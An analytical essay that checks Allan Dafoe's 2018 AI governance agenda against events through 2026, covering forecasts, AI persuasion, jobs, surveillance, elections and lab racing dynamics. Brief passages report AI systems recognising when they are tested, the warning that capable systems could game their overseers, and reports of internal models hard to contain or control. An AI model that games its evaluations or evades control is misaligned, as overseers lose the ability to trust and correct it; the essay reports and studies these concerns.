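# Allan Dafoe's 2018 "AI Governance: A Research Agenda" and what happened afterwards

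## What the 2018 agenda said and how to score it

AI governance is the study of the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) was an early attempt to map the field. It runs to 53 pages and consists largely of questions. Dafoe wrote a first draft in July 2017 and published version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. Enough has happened in the eight years since to check much of what he expected, provided one is careful about which of his sentences state expectations.

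### Dafoe, the Centre and the Institute

Dafoe is a political scientist who was a professor at Yale, where he worked on peace between great powers and on reputation and honour as motives for war, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile *Allan Dafoe*. *Governing the AI Revolution*, from CISAC, a security studies centre at Stanford, outlines a talk he gave while still at Yale. The talk's plan already had the three parts of the later agenda.

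By 2018 Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led the Institute, which worked on superintelligence and other threats to humanity's survival. GovAI's annual report for 2018 lists five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, and names the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and the Leverhulme Trust among the Centre's funders. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview that year with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe put the Centre's size at almost a dozen people.

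Dafoe left in 2021 for DeepMind, where he now directs frontier safety and governance. GovAI became an independent non-profit, and he sits on its board. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024.

### Building a city

Dafoe separates AI governance, which concerns the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use AI, from AI safety, which concerns how engineers build it. To show why governance needs early attention, he asks readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading AI lab expects that a big push would give it superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion or AI research itself within 6 to 24 months. Nobody would know which abilities would come first or how hard it would be to make them safe. He defines the AI governance problem as preparing for this scenario and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

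Dafoe divides the research into three clusters and compares them to parts of planning a new city. The technical landscape is like the facts about building materials, such as trends in the price and strength of steel. For AI, it covers what systems could do, how progress depends on computing power, talent and data, and how hard safety is. AI politics is like the competing interests of developers, residents and businesses, who may harm one another in pursuing what they want from the city. In AI, the actors are firms, governments, publics and researchers. Ideal governance is like the master plan, which sets out the infrastructure, laws and norms of the best city. Planners draw it up partly to give quarrelling parties something to agree on. The technical cluster takes 19 pages, politics 14 and ideal governance four. Dafoe admits that ideal governance is the least developed.

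Much of the agenda concerns transformative AI, which Dafoe defines as advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. He deliberately sets the threshold between an ordinary reorganisation of industries and a change as large as the industrial revolution. This is easier to meet than a threshold set at the industrial revolution, which matters when judging whether transformative AI has arrived.

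### Four sources of catastrophe

In the preface, Dafoe says he focuses on extreme risks, but adds that he does not necessarily mean they are likely or the most important ones. He concentrates on risks because they often need attention earlier than opportunities do and markets are less likely to address them. He emphasizes extreme risks because he is writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes, many of them in the effective altruism movement. The agenda therefore deliberately gives smaller harms little space, and it would be unfair to count each omission as an oversight.

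He names four sources of catastrophe:

- Robust totalitarianism. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could move power from the public to elites, and above all to leaders. Democracies could slide into dictatorship, and the dictatorships could last.
- War between great powers, possibly nuclear. If AI rewards whoever strikes first, or shifts power quickly, a state may attack to forestall a rival. AI could also speed up a crisis until humans can no longer manage it, and a war could start that nobody intended.
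- Superhuman AI that does not fully share human values. The result could be human extinction or some other permanent loss. Dafoe thinks this risk much greater if labs and countries race, since safety work plausibly takes time and resources.
- Value erosion from competition. This needs no villain and no accident. Each actor keeps having to choose between what it ultimately cares about and what keeps it competitive, and the trade-off is steep.

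Dafoe describes all four as externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and says these harms cross borders and generations. He therefore emphasizes institutions, and makes the very strong but hedged claim that building the right ones is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks.

By late 2026, AI had not caused human extinction, a war between great powers or worldwide tyranny. Dafoe's fourth risk, value erosion, would be hard to recognise even while it was happening. The absence of the other three is weak evidence against him, because he gave none of the four a probability or a date.

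### Five kinds of statement

Much of the trouble in scoring a text like this comes from treating every sentence as a prediction. Dafoe's statements fall into five kinds.

- Claims about 2018, such as "scholarly attention to the AI revolution remains negligible". These were right or wrong on the day he published them, and later changes do not count against them.
- Directional predictions, such as "AI seems very likely to increase inequality between people". They come with a direction but no size or date. Data can support or contradict them, though a slow effect may take years to show.
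- Conditionals. The AI business rewards size and gathers in places like Silicon Valley, and "If these trends persist it could lead to" a world oligopoly of AI firms. One has to check the condition first. If it fails, the rest remains untested.
- Forecasts borrowed from others, such as the experts' odds for "the next decade (~10%) or two (~25%)". Dafoe answers for choosing and describing them more than for the numbers.
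- Open questions, such as "What would we cooperate to build if we could?" These outnumber everything else. A question cannot be false, but it can turn out to matter a great deal or hardly at all.

Four verdicts are enough for any claim that can come true: happened, happened in part, did not happen, and cannot yet be judged. "Did not happen" applies only where Dafoe committed himself to a claim and events went the other way. If he said only that something could happen, and it hasn't, the verdict is "cannot yet be judged". When events show that one of his questions was important, he gets credit for asking it, but not for an answer he didn't give.

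The main date for judging the agenda is the end of 2025, a little over seven years after publication. The second is late 2026, because AI advanced fast enough in the extra year to change some of the verdicts.

### The 10% forecast

The survey figures show how the method works. Dafoe reports in his main text that AI experts see a chance of about 10% within a decade, and about 25% within two, of capabilities that could transform welfare, wealth or power on a scale comparable to the nuclear or even the industrial revolution. The numbers come from a survey he ran with Katja Grace of AI Impacts and others, but his footnote describes a much more demanding event, AI that is "better than all humans at all tasks". AI could transform an economy well before it beat everybody at everything, so the experts' odds for the event in the main text should have been higher than 10%, perhaps a lot higher.

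Dafoe also warns in the footnote that nobody had shown the respondents were calibrated (events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten), and that they were not experts in forecasting or in the large-scale development of AI. He adds, informally, that the median of more careful approaches gave a similar timeline. His own, looser claim is that AI will probably be superhuman at most important tasks within this century.

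The forecast cannot yet be judged, because the decade, counted from publication, ends in August 2028. Even then, the outcome will not settle much. A sceptic might have said 1% where the experts said 10%. If no such AI arrives, the experts will have given a 90% chance to what happened and the sceptic 99%, so the evidence will favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. If it does arrive, the evidence will favour the experts over the sceptic by ten to one, but it will also favour anyone who said 50% over the experts by five to one.

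A run of misses wouldn't prove much either. Twenty independent forecasts of 10% would all fail about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20 is 0.12). Fifty would all fail only about 0.5% of the time, so it would then be fair to call the forecaster wrong. In his appendix on forecasting, Dafoe similarly recommends near-term targets with odds close to 50%, because forecasters learn most from those.

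The experts' odds have already changed before the deadline. Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 AI researchers and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. The 10% date was four years away, compared with the ten years Dafoe had reported.

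Forecasts from November 2026 are far higher. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update", the forecasting group AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate Dwarkesh Patel published that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (AI that rapidly improves AI) would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

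These questions are worded differently, so the percentages are not exactly comparable, but the gap is too wide for wording to explain. If the original 10% is spread evenly over the decade, a little under 2% falls in the remaining twenty months. Erdil, who is on the slow side of the current debate, gives a probability roughly ten times that.

This is only weak evidence that the 2018 figure was too low. A sound estimate of 10% should rise to 40% at some point in at most a quarter of cases, because if it did so more often, it should have been higher from the start. A rise that large is therefore mildly surprising if the 2018 figure was sound. The evidence also depends on the current forecasters being right, which the next two years will test.

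### Breadth and influence

Early readers liked the agenda and commented on its length and structure. One newsletter writer on AI alignment highly recommended it, including to technical researchers, but didn't summarise it because it was so long. A reviewer of the year's safety research thought it was a good introduction to the field and liked that it covered both general AI and the narrow systems of the time. The person who posted it on a discussion forum had not finished reading it. A commenter there said most of the sections were just lists of questions for further research, though fairly complete ones, and found more conceptual structure in the pages on avoiding arms races.

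The agenda's readers were mostly specialists. GovAI says more than 50 outlets covered another 2018 report, on malicious uses of AI, but mentions no press coverage of the agenda. The agenda lasted as teaching material. AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course, later assigned Dafoe's pages on international security and ideal governance in its fourth week.

The commenter's remark points to the first obstacle to scoring, which is that a long enough list easily gets hits. Dafoe mentions cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, surveillance, persuasion, finance, engineering and science as areas that AI might transform. He also lists synthetic biology, quantum computing, hypersonic missiles and atomically precise manufacturing among other technologies worth watching. Almost any news story from the following years would match something he mentions. He concedes in the preface that the document can feel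 like a "firehose", and he deliberately doesn't say which work should come first.

A fair score must therefore consider emphasis and omissions as well as hits. The agenda doesn't rank its topics, but it shows emphasis by returning to some of them. Lie detection, for instance, comes up in the opening scenario, the first of the four catastrophes, several passages on domestic politics and the appendix. If a topic turned out to matter little, Dafoe should lose more points for returning to it repeatedly than for mentioning it once. The agenda also never mentions language models by name, though the frontier labs went on to build on them.

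The other obstacle is that people around the agenda went on to shape the events. Dafoe thanks nearly forty of them in his first footnote. Dario Amodei co-founded and runs Anthropic. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superhuman systems before he moved to Anthropic. Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board and was one of the directors who dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Jade Leung, who managed projects at the Centre, went to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the UK AI Safety Institute, as Dafoe later told 80,000 Hours.

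Dafoe himself is the clearest example of how influence complicates scoring. In 2018 he asked which AI capabilities researchers should track. His team at Google DeepMind now tests models for dangerous capabilities, and that work led to the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for managing extreme risks. He arguably foresaw this work, but he also helped bring it about. Influence can also make a sound warning look wrong, if it leads people to prevent what it warned about.

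How much the agenda's own influence should affect its score depends on what drives history, a question Dafoe studied before he turned to AI. He told 80,000 Hours that technology only opens a door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". If so, rivalry between firms and states would have developed in much the same way had nobody read the agenda, and his statements about that rivalry are a reasonably fair test of his foresight. Yet he explains his move to DeepMind by saying that at pivotal moments a lot depends on which people are present and what ideas they bring. Both views can be true of different outcomes. A few people, several of whom he knew, controlled safety practice inside the labs and the staffing of a new government institute, so a correct prediction about either should be discounted more than one about competition between great powers.

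## Which capabilities came first, and their effects on work and politics

Dafoe begins the technical part of the agenda by asking how fast and how broadly AI will improve. If AI got better at almost everything at once, studying which capabilities come first would be of little use. He lists several ways this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely any of them are.

### Routes to rapid progress

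One route is a capability that many tasks depend on. Deep learning had already improved image recognition, translation and game playing, and Dafoe suggested that "efficient meta-learning" (learning how to pick up new tasks from little data) might improve a wider range of tasks. Something close to this happened with GPT-3, a language model that learned by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers reported that it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training, which they also called meta-learning.

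Overhang has held up even better. Dafoe explains it with a toy formula in which progress equals the smallest of three inputs, min(X, Y, Z). If Z is 1 while X and Y are 0, progress stays at 0 until X and Y rise, and then it can jump. His examples of unused inputs like Z include "digitized science textbooks waiting to be read" and the internet, where the labs found most of their training data. The labs had lacked enough computing power and a network design that could learn from so much text. Google researchers published that design, the transformer, in 2017.

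The jump took years, however, because the labs had to keep adding compute to make use of the text. Dafoe later told 80,000 Hours that scaling laws are "our generation's Moore's law". These laws relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. The error falls by a roughly constant percentage with each tenfold increase in compute. People can extrapolate this trend years ahead, so it is nearly the opposite of a sudden leap, although particular abilities sometimes appear more abruptly than the average error would suggest.

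Dafoe's entire entry on money reads "Radical increases in investment in AI R&D". This happened. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI.

The most dramatic route is an intelligence explosion, driven by AI that does AI research. Dafoe gives the condition in a footnote: "Autoregressive parameter persistently above 1". If each improvement leads to another half as large, the parameter is 0.5, and an initial gain of 1 eventually adds up to 2 (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If each improvement leads to another that is 1.1 times as large, the parameter is 1.1, and the gains grow without limit.

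By 2026 AI was doing some of this research. "Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures" (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents at Anthropic that worked on ten measurable faults, such as deception, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Progress on these faults had a clear score, which makes such work easier to automate than deciding what to study. The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts of short timelines mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. But AI would also speed up research if the parameter were 0.5, so none of this shows that an explosion has begun. The verdict is "happened in part".

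### Advisors came early

In 2018 Dafoe described AI systems as narrow, meaning that a system could solve one kind of problem well but couldn't generalise as broadly as a person. He wrote that AI was near or above human level at translating, recognising faces and driving cars, but failed at Winograd schemas, which are short questions that need common sense, such as "If the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, what is too big?" This was a fair description of 2018, except perhaps for driving, since Waymo did not open its driverless taxis to the general public until October 2020, and then only around Phoenix. In 2019 a language model answered about 90% of the standard set of Winograd schemas correctly.

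Dafoe left open whether narrow tools would transform the world before general ones did. He wrote that many kinds of transformative AI might arrive "far before" common sense, but that many thinkers found the opposite plausible. But he thought personal advisors, AIs that would help citizens take part in politics, would probably come late because they "might be close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can reason broadly across domains).

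AI advisers came early. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they searched for information with them. McQue also reports that chatbots get voting facts wrong and recommend candidates, so people are consulting unreliable advisers.

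Dafoe has a partial defence, because he defines AGI by its breadth and allows that an AGI might reason less well than an adult. Today's chatbots arguably meet that definition. If they do, advisors did arrive around the same time as AGI, and his mistake was to expect both late. The verdict on his prediction that advisors would arrive late is still "did not happen", but it was a small miss because his wording was tentative.

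### Lie detection and persuasion

Lie detection, one of Dafoe's recurring topics, has so far disappointed, despite some successes. Neuroscience News' *AI Increases Lie Accusations, Changing How We Trust and Detect Deception* describes an experiment in which Nils Köbis and colleagues trained a classifier that detected written lies better than people did. Only 31% of participants asked for its advice, but most of those who did followed it.

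Language models have done worse at detecting lies. Michigan State University (2025) describes 12 experiments in which David Markowitz and colleagues had AI personas, run on a small 2024 model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, judge whether people were lying. The model did best on people's statements about their feelings towards friends, where it was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random. In interviews where human judges score over 70%, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic. In interrogations about cheating, it judged more than three-quarters of people to be lying, a bias that makes it very inaccurate when most people are honest. A stronger model might do better.

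Dafoe wrote that lie detection could change how sincere people are in politics "if effective and trusted". Trust is a problem even where the detectors work. Setionago (2026), in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, reports that people distrust a detector more when it indicates with more certainty that someone is lying. The verdict on Dafoe's claim is "cannot yet be judged", but his emphasis on lie detection looks misplaced so far.

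AI became very good at persuasion, but the political effects are hard to find. The best evidence on ability comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

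The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group shifted people's agreement and how much further the AI shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
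|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI won mostly by writing more. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

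Dafoe worried about a different kind of persuasion. He grouped persuasion with profiling individuals and mapping social networks, which suggests messages that exploit what a state knows about each person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which covers experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, reports that personalisation helped less than telling the model to argue with information, which anybody with a good model can do without a surveillance state. The experiments do support his concern about elites, because special training after the main training run made models much more persuasive, and powerful actors may have better access to it.

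People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation, which most voters haven't. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion without that agreement. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for participants who instead used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no policy question, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

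A one-point effect could still decide a close election if only one side had the chatbot and the effect carried over to votes. Campaigns experimented with AI text messages in 2026, sometimes to persuade voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that nobody has found in the real world the large effects that the studies reported. That seems right for now, and Kalla's result explains much of the difference, because people can close the chat window. Citizens of a dictatorship might find that harder, and no experiment covers them.

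### The opening scenario

Dafoe described a scenario in which a lab expects superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, and called it "urgent, though not implausible". It was a thought experiment, so it can't be judged as a forecast, but by late 2026 the leading labs had in some respects gone past it. AI already beat experts at written persuasion, one of his strategic domains, and Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" (November 2026) that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in tests.

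Dafoe imagined one lab that sees the breakthrough coming, but in 2026 several labs did, and said so publicly. He also imagined that the abilities would follow a big push, but they arrived gradually over several years, some of them in products that anyone could buy. AI that can replace the best AI researchers, which is also part of his scenario, does not exist yet, though some forecasters now expect it in 2027. The labs may be within his 6 to 24 months of that ability.

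Dafoe also repeated a warning from earlier writers on AI safety that tests may not be enough, because a capable system could "model and game" the people overseeing it. Developers now report in the system cards published with new models that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

### Jobs, inequality and the largest firms

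Dafoe says the questions about domestic politics are "generally less relevant to short timelines", by which he means AGI within ten years. If the shortest current forecasts are right, this part of the agenda mattered less than the rest by his own standard. But AI has already affected work and elections, even without AGI, and this part contains some of his firmest predictions.

Dafoe predicted that AI would increase inequality by further reducing the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, which was already falling in 2018. Capital is more concentrated among the rich than wages are, so inequality rises when income moves from wages to capital.

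The labour share did fall. "Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy..." (International Business Times, December 2026) puts employee pay and benefits at 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. AI's part in the decline remains unknown. The old trend alone would have led one to expect a further fall, and Dafoe himself cites research that attributes much of that trend to the growth of very large firms.

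Evidence about particular jobs is better. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found a 13% relative decline in employment after late 2022 among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. They compared jobs within the same firm, so a bad year for the whole firm cannot explain the gap. Part of it might be due to something that hit young programmers in particular, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

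Dafoe expected AI to displace middle-class jobs and workers to end up in worse-paid ones. The first losses seem to have fallen on people who hadn't yet got their first good job. AI's effect on inequality as a whole cannot yet be judged. The mechanism is plausible and the data have moved in the direction he expected, but nobody has separated AI's effect from other causes.

Dafoe gave two reasons why AI services might become a world oligopoly, in which a few firms capture most of the value. AI costs a lot to develop but little to supply to one more customer, and a firm with more customers collects more data, which improves its AI and attracts more customers. The first reason has proved important, since only a handful of companies can afford to train the strongest models. The second was weaker than he thought, because so much useful text was on the open internet that OpenAI and Anthropic could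 build leading models before they had many customers. This let them break into a market that Google might otherwise have kept.

This outcome has happened in part. Supply is concentrated, but the suppliers may not be keeping most of the value. OpenAI was still losing money at the end of 2025, while its users got a lot of value for a small subscription fee or for free.

### Surveillance

Dafoe thought that cheap surveillance would first shift power towards whoever could use the information, and plausibly strengthen authoritarian governments. He also thought it could have benefits, such as helping to check that states keep to agreements on AI.

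The clearest test of his worry is a study of face recognition in China, an older technology than language models. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched government purchases of face-recognition AI with records of local unrest. Local governments bought more of it after unrest, and those that bought more had less unrest afterwards. This supports Dafoe's claim about stronger state surveillance, but only for one country and one tool. It doesn't show that AI has turned any democracy into a dictatorship, which was the graver possibility he raised.

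### AI as a campaign issue

Dafoe asked whether regulating AI, or taxing AI companies, could become a target of political campaigns, "as already seems to be happening in Europe". By 2026, this had happened in the United States. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran advertisements about AI or large technology companies, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. The count may be too high, because Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies and uses a broad definition, but the increase is too large for this to explain it.

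The industry also spent money on elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns, put $79 million into races for 68 congressional seats. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The other, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

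In a Democratic primary for the House, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers, and Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) classes 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as AI boosters. These results don't show that AI cost the Republicans the election. Republicans in Congress support data centres far more than Democrats do, so most Republicans who lost would have had pro-AI records whatever the voters cared about. Measuring AI's effect would require comparing the defeated Republicans with those who kept similar seats. The cost of living and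 the president's unpopularity were also major issues.

Direct votes on data centres are better evidence of opinion. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Newsweek cites a Gallup survey from May in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

Dafoe suggested studying people already exposed to job losses or new surveillance to learn how the wider public might react. The most visible public reaction was instead to data centers near people's homes, often combined with worry about rising costs. Dafoe was right to ask about AI in campaigns, but the studies he cited linked exposure to automation with votes for Donald Trump and for the radical right in Europe. In 2026, mainly Democrats campaigned against the industry.

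Dafoe's historical comparison was Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. American intelligence knew about Soviet progress beforehand and Eisenhower's administration tried to play it down, but public alarm changed US technology policy within months. Public feeling about AI had produced no comparable federal law by December 2026. Congress had not passed any of the three major proposals described in Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), each of which would create a regulator for frontier AI and let the government block dangerous models.

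## Racing, compute and state control

Competition makes several of the agenda's four catastrophes more likely, above all the one in which developers lose control of superhuman AI. Dafoe defines a technology race by its "large gains from relative advantage". Developers in a race have strong reasons to give up other things they value, such as safety, transparency and democracy, to get ahead. His argument has four premises:

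- Whoever leads in AI gains a great deal of wealth or power.
- Developers and governments believe this.
- Caution takes time or makes systems perform worse.
- Nothing stops a rival from being less cautious.

If all four premises hold, each developer will be less careful than would be best for everyone. Dafoe hedges throughout, for example by calling a race "plausible".

### How a race lowers safety

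To explain the mechanism, Dafoe cites *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents a model built at his own institute. Several teams compete to create the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

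Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, their enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can win by choosing just under 0.3. That gives it almost a 30% chance of success, which is better than losing. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.2. The other team could then win only by giving up safety altogether, which would make disaster certain and so be no better than losing. The chance of disaster is then 80%, compared with 50% if the lead were 0.5. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

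The formulas also give averages over all possible leads. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If capabilities instead range from 0 to 4, so that skill matters more than recklessness, the two-team figure falls to 23%. The two-team risk also falls, from 67% to 50%, if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own.

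These numbers are not forecasts, and an enmity of 1 is extreme. But the model may be too optimistic in one respect, because in it fear of disaster restrains the team that is behind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which this restraint disappears. If a disaster would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, the harm cancels out when each side compares moving first with letting its rival move first.

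### Does a narrow lead make a race more dangerous?

In the 2013 model with public information, a narrower lead never makes the leader safer. Dafoe called the general claim plausible and important, but asked whether it was robust. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which he later wrote with Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, showed that it isn't. It analysed two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is weak, the laggard doesn't risk deploying early unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If they are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys early even while behind because it has little other chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

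There is a little experimental evidence that being behind encourages recklessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward. An unsafe move took them 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. Looking further, they found that players took more risks when they were behind and after their opponent had taken risks.

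The effect of position was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The effect of the opponent's last move was much clearer. In the game, risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI developer would share the harm with everybody else and so have less reason to be careful.

### The race between firms

Firms can gain a lot without being first. Anthropic released its first chatbot months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, yet it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market, according to the Associated Press article "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026). This makes the commercial race milder than the one in the model, which only one team wins.

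Dafoe listed several views on how much safety would add to the cost of a system: 1–10% if it is easy, 10–100% if it is of medium difficulty, and more than 100% if it is hard. He also listed "We don't know", which is still the right answer for superhuman AI. For current models, there are some small measurements. The Chinese lab Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (October 2026).

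Companies have a commercial reason to do some safety work. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that an assistant has to be reasonably safe and aligned to be a good product. Safety researchers developed the standard method of training models on human feedback, but he suggested that companies might have developed it anyway, perhaps two years later, because of market demand. He worries more about problems that today's products don't have, such as a system that hides its aims, because firms may not pay to solve those in time.

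Most of the evidence that competition has reduced caution concerns OpenAI. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to its team working on aligning superhuman AI. Fortune reported the next year that the team never got it. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. That month OpenAI also revised its safety policy so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause is close to Dafoe's argument that competition can reduce caution, although OpenAI added conditions, including that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

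The leading labs now test for dangerous capabilities and publish policies on extreme risks, which they did not do in 2018. This is consistent with Dafoe's argument, because safety work can grow every year and still fall short if the danger grows faster.

Anthropic's delay is the best evidence that a lab can slow down on its own despite competition. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company, which had gone public eleven days earlier, had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new one for capabilities research.

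The training delay may not have achieved much, though. The AI Futures Project estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments, and its rivals are continuing their work.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. Based on an AI Futures Project scenario, Gan assumes that three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that beats top experts at everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits research at every lab, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. If only one lab follows the rule, its rivals slow down less than they would under the common rule.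 Because the 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, the difference between the scenarios is more informative than the absolute figures.

No such rule exists. In September 2026 Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. But Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. In his model, the risk is still 53.6% if labs keep racing, even when every lab has to use a quarter of its compute for safety instead of 5%.

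All four premises hold to some degree for firms, and the weakest is that the rewards go to whoever is first. Firms raced and made some cuts to safety. Nobody knows the best level of caution, so nobody can yet say how far below it firms are.

### DeepSeek and the race between states

Governments talk about AI as a race more openly than they did in 2018. The Trump administration called its July 2025 strategy *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, and a White House press release that September, *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance*, celebrated a dinner with technology executives. The plan aimed to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres and sell American AI to allies. It also called for some caution, proposing research on interpreting and controlling AI and tests of frontier models for national security risks.

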